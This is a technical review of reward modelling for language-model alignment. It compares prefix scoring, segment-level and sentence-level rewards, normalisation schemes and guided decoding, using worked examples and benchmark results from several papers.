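*A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that Bradley-Terry training on complete responses may leave a prefix with any score. The proof treats the score of a prefix as the sum of its tokens' rewards. The preference data constrain the sum over a complete response, but many sets of token rewards have the same sum. If a three-token response should score 1.2, its token rewards could be 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, which gives its two prefixes scores of 0.4 and 0.8. They could also be 5, −5 and 1.2, which gives the prefixes scores of 5 and 0. The loss is the same in both cases because it depends only on the scores of complete responses.

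In the paper's counterexample, the reward model gives every token a reward of 0 except the last, which receives the whole score. It can rank complete responses perfectly, yet it gives every prefix a score of 0. During decoding, the formula multiplies the probability of every token that continues the text by e⁰, which is 1, so the frozen model generates text as if there were no reward model.

The exception is the end-of-sequence token, which turns a prefix into a complete response and so gets a real score. If stopping would score 2, then with w = 1.5 the guidance multiplies the odds of stopping by e³, or about 20. Even this effect is arbitrary, because the loss determines only the differences between complete responses' scores. Adding 10 to all of those scores would make the text stop almost as soon as it could, and subtracting 10 would keep it from stopping.

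Rashid and colleagues also had two people compare pairs of partial summaries and pick the more promising one in each. A response-level model agreed with them 50% of the time at a quarter of the full length, 43% at half, 50% at three quarters and 80% on complete summaries. This is weak evidence, because there were only ten pairs at each length and some dropped out as ties.

In *From Outcomes to Processes*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested response-level reward models on HH-RLHF, a dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless dialogue. They cut both responses in a pair after the same number of tokens and checked whether the models still gave the preferred one the higher score. The models did in 57% of pairs after 5 tokens and 60% after 50. Even an ideal scorer would fall short of 100%, because a response can win because of text that comes after the cut. When GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 compared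 the prefixes in place of human judges, the reward models agreed with them more than 65% of the time at every length. The reward models were apparently better at judging the text so far than at predicting which response would win.

### Training on pairs of prefixes

The most direct fix is to add prefixes to the training data. Rashid and colleagues cut both responses in a preference pair to the same number of tokens, assumed that the preferred response also had the better prefix, and applied the Bradley-Terry loss to the shortened pair. They sampled 1.5 to 2 times as many prefix pairs as there were complete pairs.

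Nobody has compared those prefixes, so the scores need a different interpretation. If V is the prefix score, then with unlimited data and a flexible enough model,

σ(V(p₁) − V(p₂)) = the probability that a response starting with p₁ beats one starting with p₂

where the probability is over the preference data. A high score therefore means that the prefix tends to belong to the winning response. It does not mean that the words so far are good.

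The equality also requires that the probabilities fit on a single scale. Suppose openings A, B and C each lead to three equally likely responses, with qualities of 2, 4 and 9 for A, 1, 6 and 8 for B, and 3, 5 and 7 for C. If people always choose the higher-quality response, A beats B in five of nine pairings, B beats C in five of nine, and C beats A in five of nine. No three scores can reproduce this cycle, however flexible the model is.

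*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, a follow-up by Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), describes a more practical flaw. A prefix's score depends on how often its continuations in the dataset happen to be poor. Suppose the dataset has three comparisons. In one, the best response, which starts with A, beats a response that starts with B. In the other two, that same B response beats poor responses that start with A. A has won only one comparison out of three, so it gets a lower score than B, even though the best response starts with A.

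Guidance from prefix pairs also fails to reproduce the result of RLHF. The RLHF objective with its drift penalty has a known solution, in which the probability of a response y is proportional to π₀(y) · e^(w · r(y)), with w equal to 1/β. Applying the same formula to prefixes of i tokens gives a policy Pᵢ over prefixes of that length, and each length has its own policy. The 2024 paper proves that guided decoding samples the next token in proportion to

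Pᵢ(first i tokens) / Pᵢ₋₁(first i − 1 tokens)

Within a single policy, the probabilities of all the ways to extend a prefix by one token add up to the probability of that prefix. Pᵢ and Pᵢ₋₁ are different policies, so in general their probabilities don't add up in this way, and the guided text does not match any single RLHF policy. A prefix score that would match one does exist:

V*(p) = (1/w) · log( average of e^(w · r(y)) over the frozen model's completions of p )

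Computing it exactly means summing over every possible completion, and the number of completions grows exponentially with the remaining length. Rashid and colleagues accept the ratio of two policies to avoid that sum.

The measured benefits of prefix-pair training are uneven. When GPT-2 Large summarized Reddit posts, a separate response-level model gave the prefix-trained method an average reward of 2.06, compared with 1.57 for ARGS, with both methods always choosing the top-scoring token. On dialogue, both methods averaged −0.97. In the 2025 follow-up, which used a newer and slightly larger Llama model for the summaries, ARGS scored 1.46 and the prefix-trained version 1.56, with standard errors of 0.16 and 0.19.

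Xie and colleagues found that plain prefix-pair training usually made results worse. They tried six search methods with two language models and had GPT-4 compare the results with unguided responses. In 11 of the 12 combinations, responses chosen using the prefix-trained reward model won or tied less often than those chosen using the original response-level model. This was true even in best-of-64 selection, which needs scores only for complete responses. The win-or-tie rate there fell from 72% to 67% with the smaller language model and from 70% to 66% with the larger one, which suggests that the inherited labels had also made the reward model worse at scoring complete responses.

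The paper's own method filters the inherited labels. It keeps a prefix pair only if a second reward model, trained on complete responses, also scores the preferred response's prefix higher, and it gives more weight to pairs with a wide gap between the two scores. This version beat the original model in 11 of the 12 combinations, in some by less than a point. At 50 tokens, its ranking of prefixes still matched the final label only about 65% of the time.

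### Predicting the final reward from every prefix

Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, use absolute ratings instead of preference pairs. Each training text has a rating R between 0 and 1, for example for how toxic it is, and the model learns to predict R from every prefix of the text. For a text of l tokens, with rₜ as the prediction after token t, the loss is

loss = Σₜ t · (rₜ − R)² / (1 + 2 + … + l)

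Later prefixes get more weight because they contain more of the evidence. With enough data, a prefix's score becomes the average rating of the training texts that begin with it. This average gives shorter texts more weight because the weights within each text add up to 1, so the same prefix counts almost four times as much in a 10-token text as in a 20-token one.

Deng and Raffel used a smaller GPT-2 as the scorer to guide GPT-2 Large. By their main measure, the guided text was less toxic than text from any other method they compared, including methods that retrain the language model. With a 65-billion-parameter language model and the same small scorer, guidance added only about 3% to the computation needed for decoding. But toxicity often shows in individual words, and the continuations had at most 20 tokens, so this was an easy case for scoring unfinished text.

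Controlled decoding, a 2024 method, averages the rewards of the frozen model's own completions of a prefix instead of those of completions in a dataset. The score is a value function for the frozen model, so a developer must retrain it for each new language model. Rashid and colleagues object to this dependence in the 2025 paper. In their example, opening A is equally likely to lead to a response with a reward of 6 or one with a reward of −6, and opening B always leads to a reward of 4. The averages are 0 and 4, so B scores higher, although only A can lead to the best response.

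That is a flaw when guidance continues after the opening and can steer A towards the 6. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) shows that the average is the optimal score when a search commits to one prefix and then returns a single completion drawn from it, so in that case B is the better choice. The table extends the example to the other meanings a prefix score can have.

| What the prefix score represents | Opening A (6 or −6) | Opening B (always 4) | Favoured opening |
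|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of belonging to the winner, when A meets B | 0.44 | 0.56 | B |
| Average final reward | 0 | 4 | B |
| Score that matches RLHF, weak guidance (w = 0.1) | 1.7 | 4 | B |
| Score that matches RLHF, strong guidance (w = 1) | 5.3 | 4 | A |
| Best possible final reward | 6 | 4 | A |

### Scoring the best completion

The 2025 paper by Rashid and colleagues proposes that a prefix should score as much as its best possible completion. Checking every completion is impossible, so their method, FaRMA, imposes a condition on neighbouring prefixes:

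V(p) = max over v of V(p + v)

If this condition holds at every step, every prefix of the best complete response has the same score as the response itself. Training alternates between the Bradley-Terry loss on complete responses and a squared penalty for breaking the condition. The reward model scores every token in the vocabulary in a single run, so finding the maximum takes less compute than in earlier designs, which needed a separate run for each candidate.

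With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, this guarantees that every prefix of the best response scores at least as high as any other prefix. In practice, training enforces the condition only on prefixes of preferred responses. Taking the maximum also tends to select tokens whose scores are overestimated, and the condition then passes the error back to earlier prefixes.

Even a perfect best-completion score can lead to the wrong choice when guidance is weak, because the decoder may not produce the best completion. With w = 0.1 in the example above, the good ending after opening A has a probability of only 77%. A then averages 3.2, compared with 4 for B, but still has the higher best-completion score.

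On the Reddit summaries, FaRMA and a policy trained with PPO both reached an average reward of 2.05, compared with 1.56 for prefix pairs. FaRMA generated 100 summaries in 5 minutes, while the other methods that score every candidate token took about 30 minutes. On dialogue, FaRMA reached 1.80 and prefix pairs reached 1.63, but that gap may be due to chance, given 50 samples and standard errors near 0.18. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the best-completion condition, because FaRMA also has a different architecture.

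### When ordinary models score prefixes well

*Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that an ordinary response-level reward model scores prefixes accurately if the text is cut in the right places. The language model writes until its uncertainty about the next token (its entropy) passes a threshold, which tends to happen where a new unit of meaning begins. The reward model then scores everything written so far. If the score is high enough, the method keeps the new segment. Otherwise, it usually discards the segment and samples another.

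With these cuts, prefix scores on HH-RLHF identified the preferred response nearly as accurately as scores for complete responses did. They also correlated strongly with the complete responses' scores, more so than prefix scores at fixed-length cuts. The method took 76 minutes to produce 100 responses from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 235 minutes for best-of-20. GPT-4 also rated its responses higher, at 6.28 out of 10 against 5.80. The entropy rule may not matter much. In a test with a different language model, Li and colleagues cut at full stops instead, and GPT-4's ratings were slightly higher than with the entropy rule (7.80 against 7.66), although the language model had to do about 55% more work.

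Scores for unfinished text can be useful even when the text is cut at fixed lengths. In *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) cut responses of up to 128 tokens into blocks of 32. Their scorer for the safety tasks was an ordinary preference model, although they call it a process reward model. On 50 prompts, the correlation between its prefix score and its final score was 0.51 after one block and 0.97 after three. They used the scores to choose each block from several candidates, with more candidates for the early blocks. With the same amount of compute, this method beat best-of-30 for all eight language models on both safety datasets, as judged by GPT-4.1.

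These results are consistent with the theorem, which describes every scorer that the loss permits, because training finds only some of those scorers. A neural network can't set the score of each prefix separately, because the same weights process all text, and it starts from a language model that already represents similar texts in similar ways. A prefix that ends at a full stop often resembles the many short complete answers covered in training, while a prefix such as "Dividing 2100 by" resembles no complete answer. This would explain why cuts at the ends of sentences or ideas work well. Developers therefore have to test each reward model and each way of cutting instead of relying on the loss.

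The correlations also overstate how useful the scores are. After three blocks of at most four, the prefix contains most of the response, so the two scores are bound to be close. Differences between prompts can also inflate a correlation. Suppose the prompt adds the same amount to the prefix score and the final score, with a variance of 4 across prompts, and the response adds an independent amount to each, with a variance of 1. The correlation across prompts is then 4/5 = 0.8, but the prefix score is useless for choosing between two responses to the same prompt. The 57% to 60% agreement that Xie and colleagues measured comes from pairs that share a prompt, which is closer to what guidance requires. However, they measured agreement with the human label, which a reward model can get wrong even when given the complete response.

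Li and colleagues go further and suggest that at their cuts the reward model approximates the frozen model's value function, but their own data is evidence against this. A true value function has the same average at every length over text that the frozen model writes, because each value is already an average over possible continuations. They found that longer prefixes score higher on average, and they raise the acceptance threshold as the text grows to compensate. The scores may still rank prefixes of similar length correctly, which is all that many search methods need.

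Prefix scores are least reliable early in a response, where choosing between candidates can help most. Quamar and colleagues found that the variance among candidates' scores fell by nearly 46% from the first block to the second and by more than 75% by the fourth. The scores therefore differ most in the first block, where their correlation with the final score was only 0.51.

Recent work on reasoning mostly trains scorers for unfinished text from the start, as with *process reward models*. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) interprets these models' step scores as the chance of a correct final answer given the prefix. These models too can have to score text that stops in the middle of a step. *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (2025) found that with one such model, scores halfway through a step explained 63% of the variance in scores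 at its end. This is a correlation of about 0.79 between the two scores, and it does not measure how well the halfway score predicts a correct answer.

*From Correctness to Utility* (2026) measures what each prefix contributes instead of using inherited labels. Small "student" models try to solve a problem with and without the prefix, and the gain is the difference in their success rates. If a student solves a problem 30% of the time without the prefix and 50% of the time with it, the gain is 0.2. The scorer then learns from pairs of prefixes with different gains, and a prefix can end at any point. Measuring each prefix separately requires many sampled solutions and works only for problems with checkable answers.

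None of these learned scores makes it safe to discard an unfinished response, because a prefix with a low score could still lead to a good one. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* treats pruning as safe only with sound checks, which reject a prefix only when no continuation could succeed. For example, a check for a 100-word limit can safely reject a response once it reaches 101 words.

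## Learning rewards for segments and sentences from whole-response preferences

The Bradley-Terry loss constrains a response-level model's scores only at the end of a response. Two methods from 2025 keep this loss and the same human preference pairs over complete responses, but their reward models score each segment of a response, and an aggregation function combines the segment scores into one number. The loss compares this number for the two responses, so the scores inside each response now affect it.

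Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, cut text into segments of a few words and average their scores. Qiu and colleagues (2025) score sentences and combine the scores with learned weights. Both papers report gains over a response-level model, but their results for sentences seem to conflict. When Yin and colleagues scored sentences instead of shorter segments, the trained policy did worse on their main measure than with one score per response.

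### How a label on the whole response reaches a segment

For a response y whose T segments score r₁ to r_T, the model of Yin and colleagues computes

e(y) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T

and training applies the Bradley-Terry loss to these averages.

A single preference pair cannot separate good segments from bad ones within a response, because the loss pushes every segment score in the preferred response up by the same amount and every score in the rejected response down in the same way. The size of each push is proportional to (1 − P)/T, where P is the probability that the model gives to the person's actual choice and T is the number of segments in the response. With P at 0.69 and ten segments, (1 − P)/T is 0.031.

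The reward model learns to score segments differently by training on many pairs of responses. A phrase such as "Here is an overview" appears about as often in rejected responses as in preferred ones, so the updates that raise and lower its score roughly cancel. The score of a phrase that answers the question rises because such phrases appear mostly in preferred responses. But the model learns only associations, so if good answers in the data also tend to contain tidy lists, list items can get high scores even where the list didn't affect the preference.

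Averaging is an assumption about how people judge text. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning*, discuss the alternatives for a model that scores tokens. Adding the scores up is the custom in robotics, where a robot may have to stand or walk for as long as possible. In text, if all the scores are positive, a sum favours long responses: five tokens worth 0.5 each beat three tokens worth 0.8 each, by 2.5 to 2.4. An average removes this advantage. A soft maximum,

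β · log( e^(r₁/β) + … + e^(r_T/β) )

comes close to the highest score when β is small, which suits tasks where one key token does more than several mediocre ones. Replacing β with −β gives a soft minimum, which comes close to the lowest score. Yang and colleagues also multiply the average and both soft functions by the mean length of the responses under comparison, so that their scale matches that of a sum. The table leaves this multiplier out and sets β to 0.1.

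| Aggregation function | Segments worth 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6 | The same with a fourth segment worth 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.80 | 2.00 |
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Soft maximum | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Soft minimum | 0.29 | 0.17 |

The same weak addition raises the response's score, lowers it or leaves it alone, depending on the function.

Yin and colleagues chose the average after looking through their training data. In one pair, which answers a question about the longest-living tree species, the preferred answer names bristlecone pines and gives their age, while the rejected one lists factors that affect how long trees live. They argue that key phrases, like the name and age here, give preferred answers a higher average quality. A soft maximum fits this example at least as well, because the preferred answer opens with a vague sentence about scientists disagreeing and is preferred for one good phrase.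 Yin and colleagues say the choice of function should depend on the task and dataset, but they don't try a different one in any of their ablations, which change one part of the method at a time.

### Cutting where the next token is hard to predict

A token often carries no meaning of its own. The vocabulary of Llama 3.1 includes "cod" and "redd", and a model that processes text from left to right has to score such a token before the word is complete. Yin and colleagues want segments that express a complete bit of meaning, and they use the instruction-tuned model to find them. At each position they compute the entropy of its next-token distribution,

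H = −Σ π₀(v) · log π₀(v)

where the sum runs over the vocabulary, and they start a new segment wherever H exceeds 1.75. With natural logarithms, this is the uncertainty of a choice among about six equally likely tokens. After "Siddhartha", the next word is almost certainly "Gautama", so the name stays in one piece. After the full name the sentence could continue in many ways, and the next token probably starts a new segment.

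*Cascade Reward Sampling*, the decoding method from 2024, splits text by the same kind of rule but scores it with an ordinary response-level model. Yin and colleagues apply the rule to the preference data before reward training, and then to every response the policy generates during PPO. Applying it during PPO should add little computation, because the drift penalty already requires the frozen model's probabilities for those responses.

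Yin and colleagues also used this rule to build their token-level and response-level reward models. A cutoff of 0 makes every token its own segment, and a cutoff of 1,000, which no real distribution reaches, makes the whole response one segment. All three designs therefore share an architecture and a training set, which makes it easy to compare the units.

The paper reports results for four cutoffs. The trained policy was much better with cutoffs from 1.75 to 2.25 than with 1.5, which produced shorter segments. With the better cutoffs, segments averaged 10 to 22 tokens. The paper equates this with 3 to 7 words, but in ordinary English it would be closer to 8 to 16, so the true segment size is somewhat uncertain.

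Segment boundaries can also come from a grammatical parser instead of entropy. *SCAR* (2025), which divides an existing response-level score among segments, uses a parser to find phrases and clauses, and suggests whole sentences for longer responses. The parser's boundaries stay the same whichever language model the developer uses, while entropy boundaries depend on the frozen model. With entropy boundaries, a policy could also in principle gain segments by writing less predictable text.

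### What segment rewards did for the trained policy

The main experiments start from Phi3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter language model. Yin and colleagues trained each reward model on a collection of public preference datasets and then trained the policy with PPO. They used three benchmarks in which a GPT-4-class model judges the answers. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often answers to 805 prompts beat those of a reference model, both as a raw rate and as a length-controlled rate that corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers. Arena-Hard measures the win rate against an early version of GPT-4 on 500 difficult queries. MT-Bench scores 80 two-turn conversations out of 10.

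| Reward model and unit of reward in PPO | AlpacaEval, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval, raw (%) | Characters per answer | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 18.89 | 14.41 | 1,473 | 25.1 | 7.33 |
| Response | 27.05 | 29.07 | 2,164 | 31.3 | 7.46 |
| Sentence | 25.56 | 32.92 | 2,626 | 32.8 | 7.51 |
| Token | 27.82 | 26.46 | 1,940 | 27.2 | 7.58 |
| Segment | 31.05 | 34.53 | 2,257 | 34.0 | 7.65 |
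| Segment-level model, one reward per response | 27.15 | 28.20 | 2,079 | 30.9 | 7.38 |
| Response-level model, one reward per segment | 14.39 | 6.46 | 691 | 11.1 | 6.61 |

Segment rewards came first on every benchmark. With 805 prompts, a win rate near 30% has a standard error of about 1.6 points if each comparison is a plain win or loss. The length-controlled scores for responses, sentences and tokens are therefore too close to rank, but the four-point lead of segments over responses is harder to attribute to chance. Results from two other models support this lead. Starting from an instruction-tuned version of Phi3.1-mini, the length-controlled win rates were 19.39 for response-level rewards, 22.48 for token-level and 26.19 for segment-level. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with a cutoff of 2.0, the rates were 21.20, 23.84 and 25.11 in the same order. On MT-Bench, the Llama versions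 differed by only 0.04 points.

The choice of reward unit also affected mathematics, which the training did not target. Phi3-mini solved 81.6% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K before reinforcement learning, 77.8% after training with response-level rewards, 86.7% with segment-level rewards and 87.3% with token-level rewards. The average score across six general benchmarks barely changed in any version, so segment-level rewards appear to have improved conversation without weakening other abilities.

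The last two rows of the table separate the effect of the reward model from the effect of how PPO uses it. When Yin and colleagues kept the segment-level model but gave the policy only the average of its rewards over the complete response, the result was about the same as with an ordinary response-level model. The gain must therefore come mostly from giving rewards during the response rather than from scoring complete responses better.

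Using a response-level model to reward segments left the trained policy with a score of 14.39, lower than before training, and cut its answers to less than half their original length. One cause is that the loss can leave prefix scores at any value, as the theorem on prefix scores shows. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trained ordinary reward models from seven base models and tested how often each could identify the better of two responses from only the first half of each. The models were right in 48.0% to 60.1% of pairs, where guessing gives 50%, compared with 83.9% to 93.5% when given complete responses.

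The answers may have shrunk to 691 characters because the summed reward counts earlier text more than once. Noise alone would not explain such short answers. A response-level model scores the whole prefix each time, so adding its scores at every segment counts the opening repeatedly. For example, a response with prefix scores of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 gets a total of 2.0, though its final score is 0.8. The same double counting makes Q-values unsafe as step rewards, and it would remain even if every prefix score were accurate. If the prefix scores are negative on average, each further segment lowers the total, and the policy does best by stopping early.

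### An average in reward training and a sum in PPO

In the method of Yin and colleagues, the reward model learns from the average of the segment scores, but PPO maximises their sum. In the table of aggregation functions, a fourth segment worth 0.2 lowers the mean from 0.6 to 0.5 but raises the sum from 1.8 to 2.0. The added segment therefore makes the response worse by the measure learned from human choices, but better by the one PPO would maximise if it used the raw scores.

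Adding a constant c to every segment score raises the average score of both responses by c, so the loss stays the same and the preference data cannot determine c. However, the sum over T segments rises by c · T, so c affects whether adding an ordinary segment raises or lowers the policy's total reward.

With one reward per response, developers usually normalise the reward by subtracting the mean score of a calibration dataset and dividing by the standard deviation. Subtracting the mean doesn't affect which response is best, because it happens once for each response. With segment rewards, the subtraction happens once per segment, so it determines how high a segment must score to raise the response's total. A segment that scores at the calibration mean adds nothing to the total, and a lower-scoring segment reduces it.

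A single mean for all segments turned out to work badly. Responses often open with a greeting or a similar stock phrase, which gets a low score because it says little. If openings average 0.1 and all segments together average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25, a perfectly normal greeting gets a reward of −1.6. PPO then trains the policy to leave it out, and Yin and colleagues describe the result as an "impolite" model. They therefore make the normalisation depend on a segment's position p = t/T, where t is the segment's number. From 60,000 sampled items in the preference data, they compute the mean and standard deviation of the scores at each position and fit two lines:

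Mean(p) = w · log p + b

Std(p) = w′ · log p + b′

Each reward r becomes (r − Mean(p)) / Std(p). For the example, suppose the fit gives Mean(p) = 0.5 + 0.2 · log p and Std(p) = 0.25 for every p.

| | Segment worth 0.9 | Segment worth 0.3 | Segment worth 0.6 | Added segment worth 0.2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three segments | 2.48 | −0.48 | 0.40 | | 2.40 |
| Four segments | 2.71 | −0.25 | 0.63 | −1.20 | 1.89 |

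With normalisation, the weak segment lowers the sum as well as the mean, but the two can still disagree. If the added segment were worth 0.4, the mean would fall from 0.60 to 0.55, but the normalised sum would rise from 2.40 to 2.69. They differ because normalisation compares a segment with typical text at the same position in other responses, while the mean compares it with the rest of its own response. The normalised sum also includes a small bonus for length. Adding a fourth segment moves the original three to earlier relative positions, where the fitted mean is lower, so their rewards rise although their words have not changed.

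In the experiments, the segment-level method outperformed response-level reward only with a position-aware normaliser. With it, the method reached a length-controlled win rate of 31.05%, four points above the 27.05% achieved with one reward per response. The win rate fell to 19.64% without any normalisation, 17.34% with one mean and standard deviation for all segments, and 20.30% with the statistics of final segments alone. All three of these versions also produced longer answers.

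The correction has a drawback that would not show up in these benchmarks. If most responses in the data end with an empty offer of further help, the correction gives an average ending of that kind a reward near zero. Training then does not push the policy to drop the offer, even if the segment-level model had correctly learned that it adds little.

### Spreading a segment's reward over its tokens

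PPO still updates the policy token by token, so a segment's reward has to be assigned to particular tokens. Yin and colleagues divide it evenly among the segment's tokens, so a ten-token segment with a normalised reward of 1 gives 0.1 to each. They compared this with two alternatives.

| Where the segment's reward goes | AlpacaEval, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval, raw (%) | Characters per answer | Arena-Hard (%) |
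|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it to the last token | 25.98 | 34.53 | 2,666 | 39.1 |
| The full amount to every token | 26.34 | 23.48 | 1,795 | 23.0 |
| An equal share to every token | 31.05 | 34.53 | 2,257 | 34.0 |

Giving every token the full reward for its segment multiplies that reward by the segment's length. Yin and colleagues noticed that long responses tend to contain some very negative segments, and multiplying these penalties made the policy write too little. Assigning the whole reward to the last token leaves the sum unchanged, yet the answers became nearly a fifth longer. They suggest that the zeros on the other tokens dilute the penalties. This version also achieved the highest Arena-Hard score in the paper, so the case for dividing the reward equally among the tokens depends on the length-controlled measure.

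Dividing a segment's reward equally among its tokens also makes credit within the segment less precise. Suppose the last token of a ten-token segment turns a true claim into a false one, and the segment's reward drops from 1 to −1. Each token's share falls from 0.1 to −0.1. PPO computes a token's advantage from the rewards at that token and after it, so only 0.2 of the total change of 2 counts directly against the last token. The other 1.8 affects only the tokens before it.

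### Scoring a sentence by the change it makes

Qiu and colleagues take a different approach to the scores themselves. Their model returns a score at the start and at the end of every sentence, and the reward for the sentence is the difference. If Vₖ is the prefix score after k sentences and V₀ is the score of the prompt alone, sentence k is worth

dₖ = Vₖ − Vₖ₋₁

Giving each sentence credit only for what it adds avoids counting the opening of the response more than once. It also fits the intuition that a sentence is good if it makes the response better than it was just before.

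Differences alone are not enough to teach the model anything about individual sentences. Take a response with three sentences and add up the changes with equal weights:

(V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + (V₃ − V₂) = V₃ − V₀

The intermediate scores cancel, as they do in a sum of advantages, and V₀ drops out when the loss compares two responses to the same prompt. The loss therefore depends only on each response's final score, as it does for an ordinary response-level model. This loss is the same for the following two models, both with V₀ = 0.

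| | V₁ | V₂ | V₃ | Changes | Equal weights of 1 | Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5, −0.7, 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Model B | 3.0 | −4.0 | 0.8 | 3.0, −7.0, 4.8 | 0.8 | 0.36 |

Averaging would also leave V₁ and V₂ unconstrained, because it only divides V₃ − V₀ by the number of sentences. This division makes the score depend on length.

Qiu and colleagues instead combine the changes with weights from an attention mechanism, a part of the network that learns how much each item in a list should count. With unequal weights the two models in the table get different totals, and the loss can now distinguish them. For K sentences with weights w₁ to w_K, we can rearrange the total as

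Σ wₖ · dₖ = w_K · V_K − w₁ · V₀ + Σ (wₖ − wₖ₊₁) · Vₖ

where the last sum runs over the sentences before the final one. Each intermediate score counts in proportion to the difference between two neighbouring weights. If the weights are equal, it drops out. If the attention mechanism gives a decisive sentence much more weight than the next, the loss puts real pressure on the score between them.

The loss does not determine a unique score for each sentence. A change of 0.4 with a weight of 0.5 contributes 0.2 to the total, and so does a change of 0.8 with a weight of 0.25. A sentence's raw change therefore doesn't measure its quality without its weight. The weights also matter when the rewards are used to train the policy. If a developer gave PPO the raw changes as rewards, they would add up to V_K − V₀, a response-level score that the loss never trained to rank responses on its own.

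*Preference Transformer* (2023), a forerunner of this design in robotics, learned step rewards from people's comparisons of robot movements. In its formula, which *PEARL* (2023) writes out, each reward depends on all the steps so far, and a preference depends on a weighted sum of the rewards. The learned weights picked out events critical to the human decision, and the method predicted preferences well enough to beat earlier approaches on navigation, locomotion and manipulation tasks. *Preference Transformer* leaves using those weights in policy training to future work, so it has the same gap between learning a weighted sum and optimising an unweighted one.

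The sentence-level model of Qiu and colleagues beat a response-level model by 2.7 points on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models rank the better of two complete responses higher. On AlpacaEval, it won 58.5% of comparisons with the response-level baseline, and 51.4% after controlling for length. A version without the score differences and the attention weights did worse than the response-level model, so splitting responses into sentences was not enough to produce the gain.

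Nikulkov makes the changes in score meaningful without weights. He keeps the usual response-level loss and adds two penalties, one for the distance between each intermediate score and the final score, and one for jumps between neighbouring tokens. The ideal intermediate score is then the expected final score given the text so far. Accuracy on half-finished responses rose to between 57.6% and 88.9%, depending on the base model, while accuracy on complete responses stayed within about half a point of the original. In one example, a model listing the first ten Fibonacci numbers wrote 10 instead of 8. The score fell sharply at the error and partly recovered as the model wrote the later numbers correctly.

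The changes still add up to the final score, but the intermediate values are no longer arbitrary. Nikulkov suggests grouping the per-token changes by sentence or step to reduce noise.

### Why sentences lost in one study and won in the other

The two studies of sentence-level rewards disagree less than their headline results suggest. Yin and colleagues found that sentence rewards beat response-level rewards on the raw AlpacaEval win rate (32.92% to 29.07%) and on both other benchmarks. Sentence rewards fell behind only after length control (25.56% to 27.05%), because they produced answers about a fifth longer. Qiu and colleagues found a clear raw win rate of 58.5%, which fell to 51.4% after length control. If they used all 805 AlpacaEval prompts, the standard error is about 1.8 points, so 51.4% is compatible with no difference. In both studies, a judge preferred the answers trained with sentence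 rewards, mostly because they were longer.

Qiu and colleagues add a result on RewardBench, which uses pairs of fixed responses, so a policy cannot improve its score by writing more. Yin and colleagues report no comparable test of their reward models. The closest is a run in which their segment-level model gave one reward per response, which showed no gain over a response-level model.

The two papers also define a sentence differently. Yin and colleagues split text at full stops, question marks and exclamation marks, but also at commas, colons, semicolons, ellipses and line breaks, so many of their "sentences" are clauses and some may be single list items. *Adaptive Segment-level Reward* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can go wrong with the example: "A bee is a kind of fruit, which is incorrect". A cut at the comma separates the false claim from the words that reject it. A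 left-to-right model scores the claim before it reaches the correction, so the policy may lose reward for a statement that is true as a whole.

The sentence baseline of Yin and colleagues also computes scores differently, scoring each sentence directly and averaging the scores with equal weights. This seems close to Qiu's method without differences and attention, which also performed worse than response-level scoring. The papers are consistent with the view that sentence-level rewards need a suitable way to score sentences and combine the scores, although no experiment has compared both designs under the same training setup.

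Normalisation may also be a factor. Answers from the sentence run averaged 2,626 characters, close to the averages of 2,420 to 2,551 for the segment runs with missing or unsuitable normalisers. If the normalisers or the division of rewards among tokens suited clauses less well than entropy segments, the effect would show first in answer length.

More recent evidence favours sentences for a different reason, training stability. In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) keep a response-level reward model unchanged and divide each of its scores among the response's sentences. To estimate a sentence's influence, they replace it with alternative wordings and measure how the response's score changes. A bargaining formula converts these influences into shares that add up to the original score. They then divide each sentence's share among its tokens.

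With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and PPO, dividing the score among sentences alone gave higher reward early in training than adjusting tokens alone, with less drift from the starting model. Adjusting tokens alone was more prone to instability at high learning rates but ended with a higher reward. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the full two-step method beat sentences alone in 54.5% of comparisons and lost in 35.4%, with the rest ties. With a separate reward model as the judge, the margin was smaller, at 49.5% to 44.6%.

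This method gives every sentence a positive share of the response's score. If a response scores 2 and a false sentence has a tenth of the influence, that sentence gets a reward of 0.2. The method can give a bad sentence less credit than its neighbours but cannot penalise it when the response scores well. Segment scores learned through a Bradley-Terry loss can be negative even when the response scores well.

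### Letting the scores choose the boundaries

Methods that split a response by entropy or punctuation place the cuts before estimating which parts are good. Li, Xiong and colleagues instead score every token first and cut where the score changes sharply from one token to the next, so that each segment contains tokens of similar quality.

Token scores fluctuate, and cutting at every change would produce many tiny segments. The method therefore uses a neutral band around a baseline b. A token counts as good if its score is above b + δ, bad if it is below b − δ, and neutral in between. With b at 0 and δ at 0.2, the scores 0.5, 0.6, −0.1, 0.4, −0.7 and −0.6 switch from good to bad only once, between 0.4 and −0.7. Without the band, the −0.1 would form its own bad segment. The idea comes from the Schmitt trigger, an electronic circuit whose output doesn't change with small variations around its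 switching point.

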